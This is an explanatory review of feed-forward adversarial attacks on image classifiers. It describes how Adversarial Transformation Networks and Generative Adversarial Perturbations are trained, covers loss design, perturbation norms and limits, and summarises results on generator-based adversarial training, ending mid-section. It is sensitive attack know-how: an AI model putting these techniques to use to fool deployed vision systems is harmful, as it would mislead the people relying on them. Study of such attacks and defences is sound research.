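# Adversarial Transformation Networks and Generative Adversarial Perturbations: Early Feed-Forward Attacks on Image Classifiers and Their Limits

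## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why train a network to produce one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that makes a classifier mislabel the image. The changed image usually looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such images "adversarial examples" and found them for every deep network they studied. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks on simpler systems back to 1988, with work on spam filters following in 2004. It still lists defence against such attacks as a problem that needs more research.

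Most early attacks computed a new perturbation for each image, using the classifier's internals. In 2017 and 2018, several groups instead trained a second neural network, a generator, to output the perturbation or the finished image in a single forward pass. The two best-known versions are described in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017).

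### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, x, and returns one number for each label, or 1,000 numbers for ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of this research. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual notation. The network first produces raw scores called logits. The softmax function then converts them into F(x), a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the one with the largest value.

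A loss function measures how far the classifier's output is from a given label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single label is J(x, y) = −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and rises to about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

Engineers train a classifier by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and changing the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same backward calculation can continue past the first layer to the image, where it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. The attacker can increase the loss for the correct label, which lowers that label's probability, or reduce the loss for another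 label t, which raises the probability of t.

### Small changes, and how to measure them

Baluja and Fischer define the attacker's problem as finding the image nearest to the original, x, that makes the classifier f give a wrong label. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker looks for the image x* that minimises the distance L(x, x*), subject to f(x*) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t, and the condition becomes f(x*) = t. Many attacks instead fix the largest perturbation allowed, epsilon (ε), and search within that limit for the image that maximises the classifier's loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks. For some images, this search may end without finding a wrong label.

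"Distance" here nearly always means one of two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. If the pixels of a four-pixel grey image, on the usual 0 to 255 scale, change by 3, −4, 0 and 12, the L2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 and the L-infinity norm is 12.

The two norms can rank changes to a real image in opposite order. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Shifting every value by 10 gives an L-infinity norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 3,880, while changing a single value from 0 to 255 makes both norms 255. An L-infinity limit of 10 therefore allows the faint change everywhere but not the single bright dot, and an L2 limit of 2,000 allows the dot but not the faint change. Many authors rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where a change of 10 becomes 0.039, so an epsilon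 quoted without its scale is close to useless. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human sight exactly.

### The attacks available by 2017

Per-image optimization treats every picture as its own minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, to find the perturbation r that minimizes c·|r| + loss(x + r, t) while keeping all pixels in the valid range. The constant c balances the size of the perturbation against the success of the attack. Nobody knows the right value beforehand, so the attack has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values. The resulting perturbations are small. Over 64 images attacked on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or less than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. But the method is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it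 on a laptop at more than 50 seconds per image, for a network that classifies the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes a perturbation in one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This took 180 milliseconds on the same laptop and network. Such a crude step works, they argue, because networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. Shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn, which can be large even when ε is small, because n can be 150,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. An ε that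 large is tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white. The method was less effective on ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that it halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier at the smallest ε they tried, but that raising ε lowered accuracy hardly any further until ε passed 32 out of 255.

Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after each step. In the basic version by Kurakin and colleagues, each step changes every pixel value by 1 and clips the result to stay within ε of the original. With ε at 16, this takes 20 steps. They also tried a targeted version aimed at the label the classifier rated least likely, because many ImageNet labels are so similar that an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse two breeds of sled dog. The targeted version caused most images to be misclassified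 even at fairly small ε. DeepFool, another iterative attack, treats the classifier as linear around the current image at each step, computes the shortest route to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes), and moves there. It took 1.1 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network where L-BFGS had taken more than 50, and its perturbations were slightly smaller.

These attacks differ in speed, but they all must compute new gradients for every new image, which requires access to the classifier.

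### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, avoided computing a new perturbation for each image by looking for a single pattern v that works on nearly any image. They required the norm of v to stay within a set limit, and v to change the predicted label on at least a chosen share of images.

Their algorithm builds v up image by image. It starts with v = 0 and adds v to the first training image. If the predicted label has already changed, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, DeepFool finds the smallest extra push that moves the perturbed image across a decision boundary, and the algorithm adds that push to v. It then projects v back inside the limit, by clipping each entry for an L-infinity limit or shrinking the whole pattern for an L2 limit. A push that changes the label of image 200 may undo the change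 for image 3, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once v changes enough labels across the whole set.

The pattern was built from 10,000 training images and limited to a norm of 2,000 in L2 or 10 in L-infinity, on the 0 to 255 scale. Both limits are 4% of the norm of an average ImageNet image, which is about 50,000 in L2 and 250 in L-infinity. Under the L-infinity limit, the pattern changed the predicted label on 93.7% of unseen images for a classifier called VGG-F, and on 77.8% for the deeper VGG-19. A pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per label, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions. The classifiers also tended to assign the perturbed images to a few dominant labels that nobody had specified.

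### The same classifier, or a different one

The success figures so far come from the white-box setting, where the attacker tests the perturbation on the same classifier whose gradients helped produce it. In the transfer setting, the attacker makes the perturbation using one classifier, the surrogate, and tries it on another. The transfer setting is the more realistic threat because owners of commercial systems seldom release their weights.

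Szegedy and colleagues reported that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial examples carried over between digit classifiers, but their figures varied widely. The share was 87.1% between two simple linear classifiers, while perturbations made for one small two-layer network caused errors on only 6.6% of images on a slightly wider one. Transfer rates for universal patterns fell between these two figures. The VGG-19 pattern changed 73.5% of labels on the closely related VGG-16 and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. A pattern made on ResNet-152 changed 84.0% on that network and about half or slightly less on the five others.

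A perturbation that works better against the classifier it was made on can work worse against another. Wang and colleagues made perturbations on a ResNet-50 classifier with a limit of 16 out of 255 and compared one gradient-sign step with ten. One step succeeded on 49.2% of images against ResNet-50 and 54.6% against VGG-16. Ten steps, which follow ResNet-50's gradients more closely, raised success against ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it against VGG-16 to 36.5%. A generator trained on one classifier's gradients could have the same problem.

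### Three ways to count success

Papers in this field report at least three different percentages. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The error rate is the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels incorrectly, including any it already got wrong before the perturbation. Target accuracy is the share of perturbed images that receive the label the attacker chose.

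Imagine ten images, none of them showing an ostrich, and a targeted attack that aims at "ostrich":

| Images | Clean prediction | Prediction after the attack | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | correct | "ostrich" | all three measures |
| 4 and 5 | correct | another wrong label | fooling rate and error rate |
| 6 to 8 | correct | still correct | none |
| 9 and 10 | wrong, but not "ostrich" | the same wrong label | error rate only |

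This one attack has a fooling rate of 50%, an error rate of 70% and a target accuracy of 30%. If the perturbation changed the prediction for image 10 to the correct label, the fooling rate would rise to 60% and the error rate would fall to 60%.

The gap between error rate and fooling rate can be large. CaffeNet, one of the classifiers in the DeepFool tests, mislabelled 42.6% of clean ImageNet pictures, so an attack that changed nothing would have an error rate of 42.6% and a fooling rate of zero. Poursaeed and colleagues treat accuracy and fooling rate as closely linked because they assume the classifier does well on clean images, which is fair for a strong classifier but less so for CaffeNet. Images that already have the target label before the attack can also affect target accuracy, and Baluja and Fischer leave them out of their count.

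### Pay once, then run forward

In early 2017, an attacker could use an iterative attack, which fitted the perturbation to the image but needed the classifier and several rounds of gradients each time, or a universal pattern, which took one addition per image but ignored the image's content. A trained generator offers a way to fit the perturbation to each image with an amount of computation closer to that of the universal pattern.

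In rough outline, training passes an image through the generator and gives the result to the target classifier. A loss function measures how close the classifier's output is to the mistake the attacker wants. The gradient of that loss passes back through the classifier to the generator, and only the generator's weights change. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. Each new image needs one forward pass and no gradients, so Baluja and Fischer expect a generator no larger than the classifier to be faster than even the fast gradient sign method. Poursaeed and colleagues also train generators for universal patterns. They wanted more effective patterns, not a faster attack, since adding a fixed pattern already takes almost no computation.

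Baluja and Fischer point to a close parallel in artistic style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. Leon Gatys and colleagues did this in 2015 by freezing a trained classifier and adjusting the photograph's pixels, step by step, until statistics inside the network matched those of the painting. This procedure is very close to an adversarial attack with a different loss. Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Networks*, replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a trained network. For textures, the optimizer needed about 10 seconds to match the loss that their network reached in 20 milliseconds. Training took two hours, so on those figures the network saves time overall after roughly 720 images. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, reported a similar speed-up for style transfer,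 and Poursaeed and colleagues later borrowed their generator design.

Texture networks were faster than the optimizer, but each handled a single style, and for some styles the results were plainly worse. In *Improved Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) acknowledged "reduced performance" in the fast networks generally, with poorer stylized images and less varied textures. They narrowed the gap with a different normalization layer and a loss term that favours variety. The lack of variety is more worrying for an attacker, because an attack generator can have the same problem. A texture network whose loss measures only texture can lower that loss while producing nearly the same picture every time. Similarly, a generator trained only to cause misclassification can put almost the same pattern on every image, in which case the attacker has trained a network to produce something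 close to a universal perturbation.

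## How does an Adversarial Transformation Network work?

An Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN) takes an image and returns an altered copy that the target classifier should mislabel. Baluja and Fischer define targeted and non-targeted versions but test only targeted ones, each trained to produce one particular wrong label. An ATN for "zebra" should turn any photograph into one that looks much the same but is labeled "zebra" by the classifier.

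### The training objective

The altered image should stay close to the original, and the classifier should get it wrong in the chosen way. Each of these demands becomes a loss, and training looks for the generator weights that minimise the weighted sum of the two over all training images xᵢ:

Σᵢ [ β · L_X(g(xᵢ), xᵢ) + L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), f(xᵢ)) ]

Here g is the generator and f is the target classifier. L_X measures how far the altered image is from the original, and Baluja and Fischer use the L2 distance. L_Y measures how far the classifier's output on the altered image is from a goal derived from its output on the original. β sets the weight of L_X relative to L_Y. Without L_Y, the generator could bring the total loss to zero by copying its input.

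One training step goes like this:

1. The frozen classifier receives the original image x and returns its probabilities, y.
2. A "reranking" function moves the target label t to the top of y. The result, r(y, t), is the goal.
3. The generator turns x into the altered image x′.
4. The same frozen classifier receives x′ and returns y′.
5. L_X compares x′ with x, and L_Y takes the L2 distance between y′ and r(y, t).
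6. The gradient of L_Y runs back through the classifier to the pixels of x′ and on into the generator, where the gradient of L_X joins it. The optimizer then adjusts the generator's weights.

Training doesn't require correct labels because its goal depends only on the classifier's output for the clean image. Any set of unlabelled photographs can therefore serve as training data. If the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a wolf for a husky, training takes "husky" as the starting point.

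### Reranking

Baluja and Fischer's function sets the target label's probability to α times the largest value in y, leaves the other values unchanged, and rescales the list to add up to 1. The factor α must be greater than 1, and they used 1.5 throughout. This goal is milder than the simplest one, which would give the target label a probability of 1 and every other label 0.

Suppose a classifier with three labels returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacker wants it to choose the third. The third value becomes 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, which gives (0.7, 0.2, 1.05). Dividing by the sum, 1.95, gives about (0.36, 0.10, 0.54). The third label now has the highest probability, and the first is still 3.5 times as likely as the second.

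Keeping the other labels in order requires a smaller change. If a handwritten 3 also looks a bit like an 8, the classifier will probably rank 8 second because the image really does contain some features of an 8. A goal that wiped out both labels would push the generator to remove those features too. In the three-label example, the reranked goal is an L2 distance of 0.56 from the original output, while the all-or-nothing goal (0, 0, 1) is 1.16 away. With α at 1.5, the reranked goal also never gives the target label more than 60% unless that label already ranked first, so the generator gains nothing by making the classifier very sure of its mistake. That should help keep the changes small, but it may also leave the altered image closer to the decision boundary.

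Baluja and Fischer give the example of a handwritten 3 from MNIST for which the classifier ranks the labels 3, 8, 5, 0 and so on. The ATN for "7" should produce an image ranked 7, 3, 8, 5, 0. The trained networks came fairly close to this. In the successful attacks, the non-target labels moved by about one place on average.

Baluja and Fischer trained three generator designs with three values of β for each of the ten target digits, or 90 networks. Cutting β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised target accuracy for every design, in one case from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. At the highest β, they found no 0 that the network could turn into a "1". The generators left the empty background alone and mostly altered the shading within the strokes, whereas many earlier attacks produced scattered speckle. Digits altered to pass as a 1 often had their vertical strokes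 emphasised.

### Adding a pattern or redrawing the image

An ATN can take either of two forms. The perturbation version, or P-ATN, computes a pattern G(x) and adds it to the image: g(x) = tanh(x + G(x)). The tanh function keeps every output between −1 and 1, the range of valid pixel values. With small starting weights, G(x) begins near zero, so training starts from something close to the original picture. (It is not exactly the original. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, a pure white pixel would come out light grey even if G added nothing.)

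The other version, which Baluja and Fischer call adversarial autoencoding, redraws the whole image. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the reconstruction must also keep L_Y low, so the network has to alter the image as it rebuilds it. All the MNIST generators above used this version.

Baluja and Fischer tried both forms on ImageNet photographs, with Inception ResNet v2 (IR2) as the target classifier. They used four generator designs, one of them in both forms, and trained each of the five resulting versions separately for four target labels (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra), for a total of 20 networks. Each network trained for only 6,400 steps of 20 images, about a tenth of the training set. The autoencoding networks hit their targets more often overall, and the designs changed the images in quite different ways.

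| Generator | Weights | Form | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR2-Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | redraws | checkerboard patterns |
| IR2-Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | adds a pattern | a pattern along the edges or in the corners |
| IR2-Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | redraws | no checkerboard, but very smooth images |
| IR2-Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | redraws | checkerboard patterns |
| IR2-Conv-FC | 233.7 million | adds a pattern | recognisable pieces of the target object |

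The checkerboards come from deconvolution, a common type of layer that enlarges a small grid of features into a full-size image. IR2-Resize-Conv avoids them by enlarging the grid with interpolation instead.

All three autoencoding designs lost fine detail, and Baluja and Fischer offer a plausible explanation. These networks shrink the image before rebuilding it, so they cannot recover the exact position of an edge. A sharp edge in slightly the wrong place increases L_X more than a blurred one, so training favours blur. Some error is therefore unavoidable in detailed parts of the photograph, and a generator can change those parts without increasing L_X much further. Many of the networks barely changed the sky in a picture of a dog but changed a lot around the edges of the dog's face. In one version, a few orange dots on the face were enough for IR2 to label the picture "volcano". A space shuttle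 became a "zebra" after the generator made the lines on the tarmac darker and more organic.

### The same pattern on every photograph

The perturbation networks, by contrast, each added roughly the same pattern in the same place to every image. IR2-Conv-FC trained for "soccer ball", for example, always put a faint piece of a ball in the lower left corner. These patterns were in effect universal perturbations, an outcome that the texture networks' results had suggested was possible.

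Baluja and Fischer suggest that a pattern near the border is less likely to disturb the ranking of the other labels, which keeps L_Y low. For IR2-Conv-FC, they also point to the final layer, which sets each of the image's 268,203 colour values separately, so the network can store a picture and reproduce it whatever the input. IR2-Base-Deconv lacks such a layer and applies the same filters everywhere. It can distinguish positions mainly by the padding at the image's border, which may be another reason its patterns appeared there.

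The evidence for this is visual. Baluja and Fischer picked four photographs before training, to avoid choosing flattering ones afterwards, but they did not measure how similar the patterns were. A later experiment suggests that an attack may need little information from the image. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained several non-targeted generators against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with changes of at most 8/256 of the pixel range. The classifier's accuracy on clean test images was 91.6%. A generator given the image cut this to 6.1%. A generator given only the image's correct label, which could therefore produce just ten fixed patterns, cut it to 11.2%.

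The 2017 preprint describes ATN output as having "exceptional diversity". That is a fair description of the differences between designs, and of the autoencoding networks, which altered each photograph in its own way, but not of a single perturbation network. Baluja and Fischer presented the conference version, *Learning to Attack* (2018), at AAAI, an AI conference. Its abstract no longer mentions diversity and instead emphasizes that the attacker can control which mistake the classifier makes, and that the attacks give "startling insights" into the classifier's weaknesses. The method and the two test beds, MNIST and Inception ResNet v2, are the same.

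### Extra information, and ten generators at once

Baluja and Fischer also tested whether a generator does better when it receives, along with each digit, the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, which are the numbers the classifier uses to compute its final scores. They expected the activations to help the generator keep the image and the label order intact.

Target accuracy hardly improved, rising in five of the nine combinations of design and β and falling in four. Among successful attacks, the original label ranked second more often in all nine combinations, by 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points. This gain is small given that the attacker now has to run the classifier on every new image to get the activations.

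Another pair of experiments used all ten digit generators together. In the parallel test, each of 1,000 digits went through the ten generators separately, and 283 digits fooled the classifier in all ten versions. Generators of this design succeeded 82.5% of the time on average. If their failures had been independent, only about 150 to 180 digits would have passed all ten, so the failures must have clustered on certain digits that were hard to make the classifier misread.

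In the serial test, the first generator altered the original digit, and each later generator altered the previous one's output. This time, 741 of the 1,000 digits fooled the classifier at every stage. The higher count overstates the attack's strength, because by the ninth step most of the images were so degraded that a person usually could not recognise them, and an unrecognisable digit is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Each generator weakened the existing strokes and added only a few pixels, so the digit faded and left less for the next generator to overcome.

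Chaining the generators also failed to preserve the label order. After an 8 had passed through the generators for 0 and then 1, the ranking should have been 1, 0, 8. But the generators had trained only on clean digits, and the second could easily destroy the faint marks that the first had added to produce a "0". Baluja and Fischer thought that training on already altered images might fix this, but left it to future work.

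### Using the generators to train better classifiers

Adversarial training adds adversarial images, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. By 2017 it was a leading defence, but Kurakin and colleagues had found that it protected a classifier only against the kind of attack used in training. Baluja and Fischer thought the variety of ATN images might help with this. They sketched a procedure but did not run it.

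Partway through a classifier's training, engineers would train a set of ATNs against it, each for a randomly chosen label. They would then replace part of every training batch with ATN images, using only those that fooled the current classifier and stayed close enough to the original. When an ATN stopped producing successful images, they would replace it with a new one trained for another random label. This is conceivable because an ATN for IR2 took hours to train, while IR2 itself took weeks.

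Researchers who took up the idea mostly simplified it, training one non-targeted generator alongside the classifier so that the two networks improved against each other. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, first showed why a defender might want to include such generators. They trained an MNIST classifier to withstand gradient-sign attacks, and its error rate was at most 8.5% against every such attack they tried. A trained attack network under the same perturbation limit raised the error rate to 95.6%.

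Training against the attack network instead worked well on MNIST but badly on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, the defended CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 24.8% against attack networks and 73.3% against the one-step fast gradient sign method. An undefended classifier's error rate against that method was only slightly higher, at 79.0%. The defence worked against the attack used in training but hardly at all against a very basic one, which is the same weakness Kurakin and colleagues had described.

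Two later groups got contradictory results from generators that see only the image, as an ATN does. Both tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, with nearly the same perturbation limit. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, found that training a classifier against such a generator gave practically no protection. Accuracy fell from 94.5% on clean images to 0.01% under a 20-step attack. When their generator also received the classifier's gradient, accuracy under attack was 51.2%, or 54.3% with a two-step version of the generator. Standard adversarial training, which uses PGD images, reached 47.0%.

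Wang and Yu report that a classifier trained against an image-only generator reached 44.3% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with 41.2% for PGD training, although their written discussion ranks PGD training higher. Their classifier also kept 91.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 75.3% for PGD training. On MNIST, PGD training gave better protection.

The gap between 0.01% and 44.3% is too large to be explained by ten extra attack steps. The training procedure is a more likely cause. Wang and Yu noticed that the classifier tended to overpower the generator, so they updated the generator five times on each batch and added a penalty term to stabilise training. The two groups also used different classifiers, so it is unclear from these results alone which difference mattered most.

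Such figures also call for caution because they can depend on how long the attack runs. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against a generator that turns random numbers into perturbations. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it classified 57.5% of images correctly, compared with 45.9% for a classifier given standard adversarial training. But its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 48.6% as the attack went from 7 steps to 100, while the adversarially trained classifier lost only about 4 points. Against a 100-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 46.5% for the adversarially trained classifier. Much of its apparent advantage came from attacks that stopped too early. Generator-based training often preserved accuracy on clean images, but these results don't support the hope that it would protect against attacks in general.

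### One label per network, and no cap on the change

One practical limit of the design is that each targeted ATN is trained for a single target label. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels with the smallest of the generators above would take 1,000 training runs and 3.4 billion weights in total. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) later proposed a single multi-target network that needs training only once.

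The second limit is that nothing caps the size of the perturbation. The weight β penalizes change, but the generator can still make a large change if doing so lowers L_Y enough. The tanh function only keeps pixel values valid and would allow a pixel to go from black to white. L_X also doesn't depend on where the change falls. In a 299 by 299 photograph, turning a patch of 30 by 30 pixels from black to white gives about the same L2 distance as shifting every value in the image by a tenth of its range. This helps explain how a perturbation network could draw part of a soccer ball in one corner without too large a penalty. The lack of a cap also makes an ATN's results hard to compare with those of attacks with a stated epsilon, because the same network can change two images by quite different amounts.

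Baluja and Fischer suggested that a second network, trained to tell real images from altered ones, might make the output more realistic. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) built an attack with such a network in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. The second network encourages realism but does not enforce a numerical limit on the changes, which a competition with a fixed epsilon requires. In *CAAD 2018*, Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) therefore changed the ATN's loss functions to keep the images within an L-infinity limit. Their entry placed second in the non-targeted task of the CAAD 2018 contest.

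## How do Generative Adversarial Perturbations keep the change within a fixed limit?

Unlike ATNs, Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) enforce a fixed limit on the size of the change. Poursaeed and colleagues objected that without such a limit, an ATN's changes might be large enough for someone to notice. They therefore added a step after the generator that scales down any perturbation exceeding the limit before it reaches the image. This step runs both during and after training, so the limit also holds for images the generator has never seen.

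Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) uses the same design for the targeted, image-dependent attacks of the ATN experiments, and also for universal attacks, non-targeted attacks, and attacks on networks that label every pixel of a scene.

### One design, two inputs

GAP computes the perturbed image x̂ as follows:

x̂ = clip(x + s · f(z)), where s = min(1, ε / ‖f(z)‖)

The generator f turns its input z into a pattern the size of the image, and the factor s shrinks the pattern if its norm is above ε. After the pattern is added to the image, clipping moves any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value, so a pixel at 250 that is raised by 10 ends up at 255. The frozen classifier then labels the clipped image x̂, and the gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier to update the generator, as with an ATN.

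In an image-dependent attack, z is the image x. In a universal attack, z is a pattern of random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn once and kept fixed. The rest of the design is the same.

Because the input z is fixed, the photographs affect the generator only through the loss. After training, the attacker runs the generator once, saves the pattern and can discard the network. The universal version is therefore an indirect way to search for a single pattern. Training adjusts the weights of the network that produces the pattern, whereas earlier methods adjusted the pattern's pixel values directly.

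Poursaeed and colleagues also considered a generator that outputs the whole image, as the autoencoding ATNs did. They preferred one that outputs only the perturbation because it gave them better control over the perturbation's size. This should also prevent the blur that the autoencoding ATNs produced, since the perturbation is added to the original photograph, which the generator doesn't have to reconstruct.

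### U-Net and ResNet generators

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* tried two existing network designs. One, the U-Net, has an encoder, which shrinks the image in stages to a small grid of features, and a decoder, which enlarges the grid again. Skip connections copy features from each encoder stage to the matching decoder stage, so details such as the position of an edge can bypass the small grid. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, measured how much skip connections help when a network draws street scenes from maps of labels. A separate segmentation network recovered the right label for 55% of pixels in the U-Net's pictures, compared with 29% in pictures from the same kind of network without skip connections.

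The ResNet generator comes from the style-transfer work of Johnson and colleagues. Its first two layers each halve the image's width and height, a series of residual blocks processes the smaller grid, and two more layers restore the original size. Each residual block computes a correction and adds it to its own input, so a block can easily pass its input through unchanged.

First shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height lets a layer use four times as many filters for the same amount of computation. Each 3 by 3 layer also extends the region of the input that can affect one output pixel by 8 pixels, compared with 2 at full size. Johnson and colleagues wanted this larger region because a painting style changes large areas coherently. It probably also helps an attack generator draw large shapes.

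The ResNet generator did better in most of the GAP experiments, although Poursaeed and colleagues used a U-Net for universal patterns with an L2 limit.

### Scaling, cutting off and penalising

Suppose the generator outputs the changes (40, −20, 8, 0) for a four-pixel grey image, and the L-infinity limit is 10. The largest change is 40, so the scaling factor s is 10/40, or 0.25. Multiplying every change by s gives (10, −5, 2, 0). An L2 limit works the same way, so if the limit is 2,000 and the pattern has an L2 norm of 5,000, s is 0.4.

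If the largest change had been 6, s would have been 1 and the pattern would not have changed. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the scaled output as having a "fixed norm", but the formula only sets a maximum. In practice the difference may be small, because the loss does not reward a weaker perturbation.

The other ways of controlling size treat the same pattern differently:

| Method | What happens to (40, −20, 8, 0) | Result |
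|---|---|---|
| Scaling the whole pattern | every value shrinks by the same factor | (10, −5, 2, 0) |
| Cutting off each pixel separately | values beyond 10 or −10 move to the limit | (10, −10, 8, 0) |
| Similarity penalty | nothing, though training added a cost for large changes | (40, −20, 8, 0) |

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses an iterative attack that clips the change to each pixel separately. The generator in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) outputs a whole image, then moves any pixel that differs too much from the original back to the limit. Clipping keeps the weaker parts of the pattern at full strength but distorts its proportions. In the example, the first change was twice as large as the second before clipping and the same size afterwards.

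Scaling preserves the pattern's proportions, so one extreme value can make everything else faint. If a generator outputs 400 at one pixel and 20 everywhere else, the scaled pattern is 10 at that pixel and 0.5 elsewhere. This pattern would probably fool few classifiers, so training should make the generator less likely to produce it.

The two rules also affect the gradient differently. When the cut-off reduces a change from 40 to 10, a slightly larger or smaller output would still give 10, so no gradient passes through that pixel. Under scaling, the generator's output at that pixel still affects the result because it sets the factor by which all the others are scaled. But once a pattern is above the limit, doubling all its values leaves the scaled result unchanged, so the generator can lower the loss only by changing the pattern's shape.

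The similarity penalty used by Baluja and Fischer works only through training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAP++* that minimising such a penalty cannot guarantee that the trained generator will respect a limit on new images, so they adopted GAP's scaling rule. The scaled change also stays within the limit after the final clipping step, which moves invalid pixel values back into the valid range. The original pixel is already in that range, so clipping can only bring the changed value closer to the original.

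However, the guarantee covers only the size of the change, so a change within the limit can still be visible. Metzen and colleagues judged that people would notice noise with an L-infinity limit of 10 only on closer inspection.

The choice of norm can also affect the attack's strength. In targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, Mao and colleagues found scaling much more effective with an L-infinity limit than with an L2 limit. They suggest that under L-infinity the generator mainly has to learn the pattern's structure, while under L2 it must also find the right strength for each pixel from a wide range. Their comparison depends on how they matched limits across the norms, and there is no standard method for doing this.

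### What the logarithm does

All the GAP losses use the cross-entropy H = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives some label on the perturbed image. Training minimises one of three losses:

- The non-targeted loss is −log H for the correct label. Minimising it makes H larger and so lowers the correct label's probability.
- The least-likely-class loss is log H for the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability on the clean image. This is also a non-targeted attack, since the attacker has no interest in which label that turns out to be.
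- The targeted loss is log H for the label t that the attacker chose.

The first loss requires correctly labelled training images, which ATN training doesn't. Of the other two, one requires only the classifier's output and the other only the attacker's choice of target class. Poursaeed and colleagues found that the two non-targeted losses gave similar results, but that a third non-targeted loss, computed from the logits, worked best for the Inception classifier.

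The unusual feature is the extra logarithm, since H already contains one. By the chain rule, the gradient of log H is the gradient of H divided by H:

∇ log H = ∇H / H

Taking the logarithm of the cross-entropy H changes the length of each image's gradient but not its direction, so it changes how much each image contributes when gradients are combined over many images. The derivative of H with respect to the label's logit, its raw score, is p − 1, where p is the label's predicted probability, so its size is 1 − p. With the logarithm, the size becomes (1 − p) / (−log p).

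| Probability p of the label in the loss | H | Size of the gradient without the logarithm | Size with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

In a non-targeted attack, p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so a high p means the attack has not yet worked. Without the logarithm, images with a high p would have the weakest gradients, and images the classifier already got badly wrong would dominate training. The logarithm reverses this, so training focuses mostly on images the classifier still gets right.

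In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the target label, and the logarithm has the opposite effect. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the most weight to images that are far from the target label. The logarithm reduces their weight to about a ninth and still gives weight to images that the classifier already assigns to the target. This could make successful attacks more robust, but it could also lead the generator to neglect the hardest images.

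Poursaeed and colleagues say only that the non-targeted loss gave good results in experiments, so it is unclear how much of GAP's performance comes from this reweighting. The reweighting also depends on taking the logarithm for each image separately, as their formulas do. A program that averaged H over a batch of images before taking the logarithm would divide every gradient in the batch by the same number.

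### Fooling several classifiers at once

A generator can also train against several classifiers. Each receives the same perturbed image, and the total loss is a weighted sum of their separate losses:

l = λ₁ · l₁ + λ₂ · l₂ + … + λₘ · lₘ

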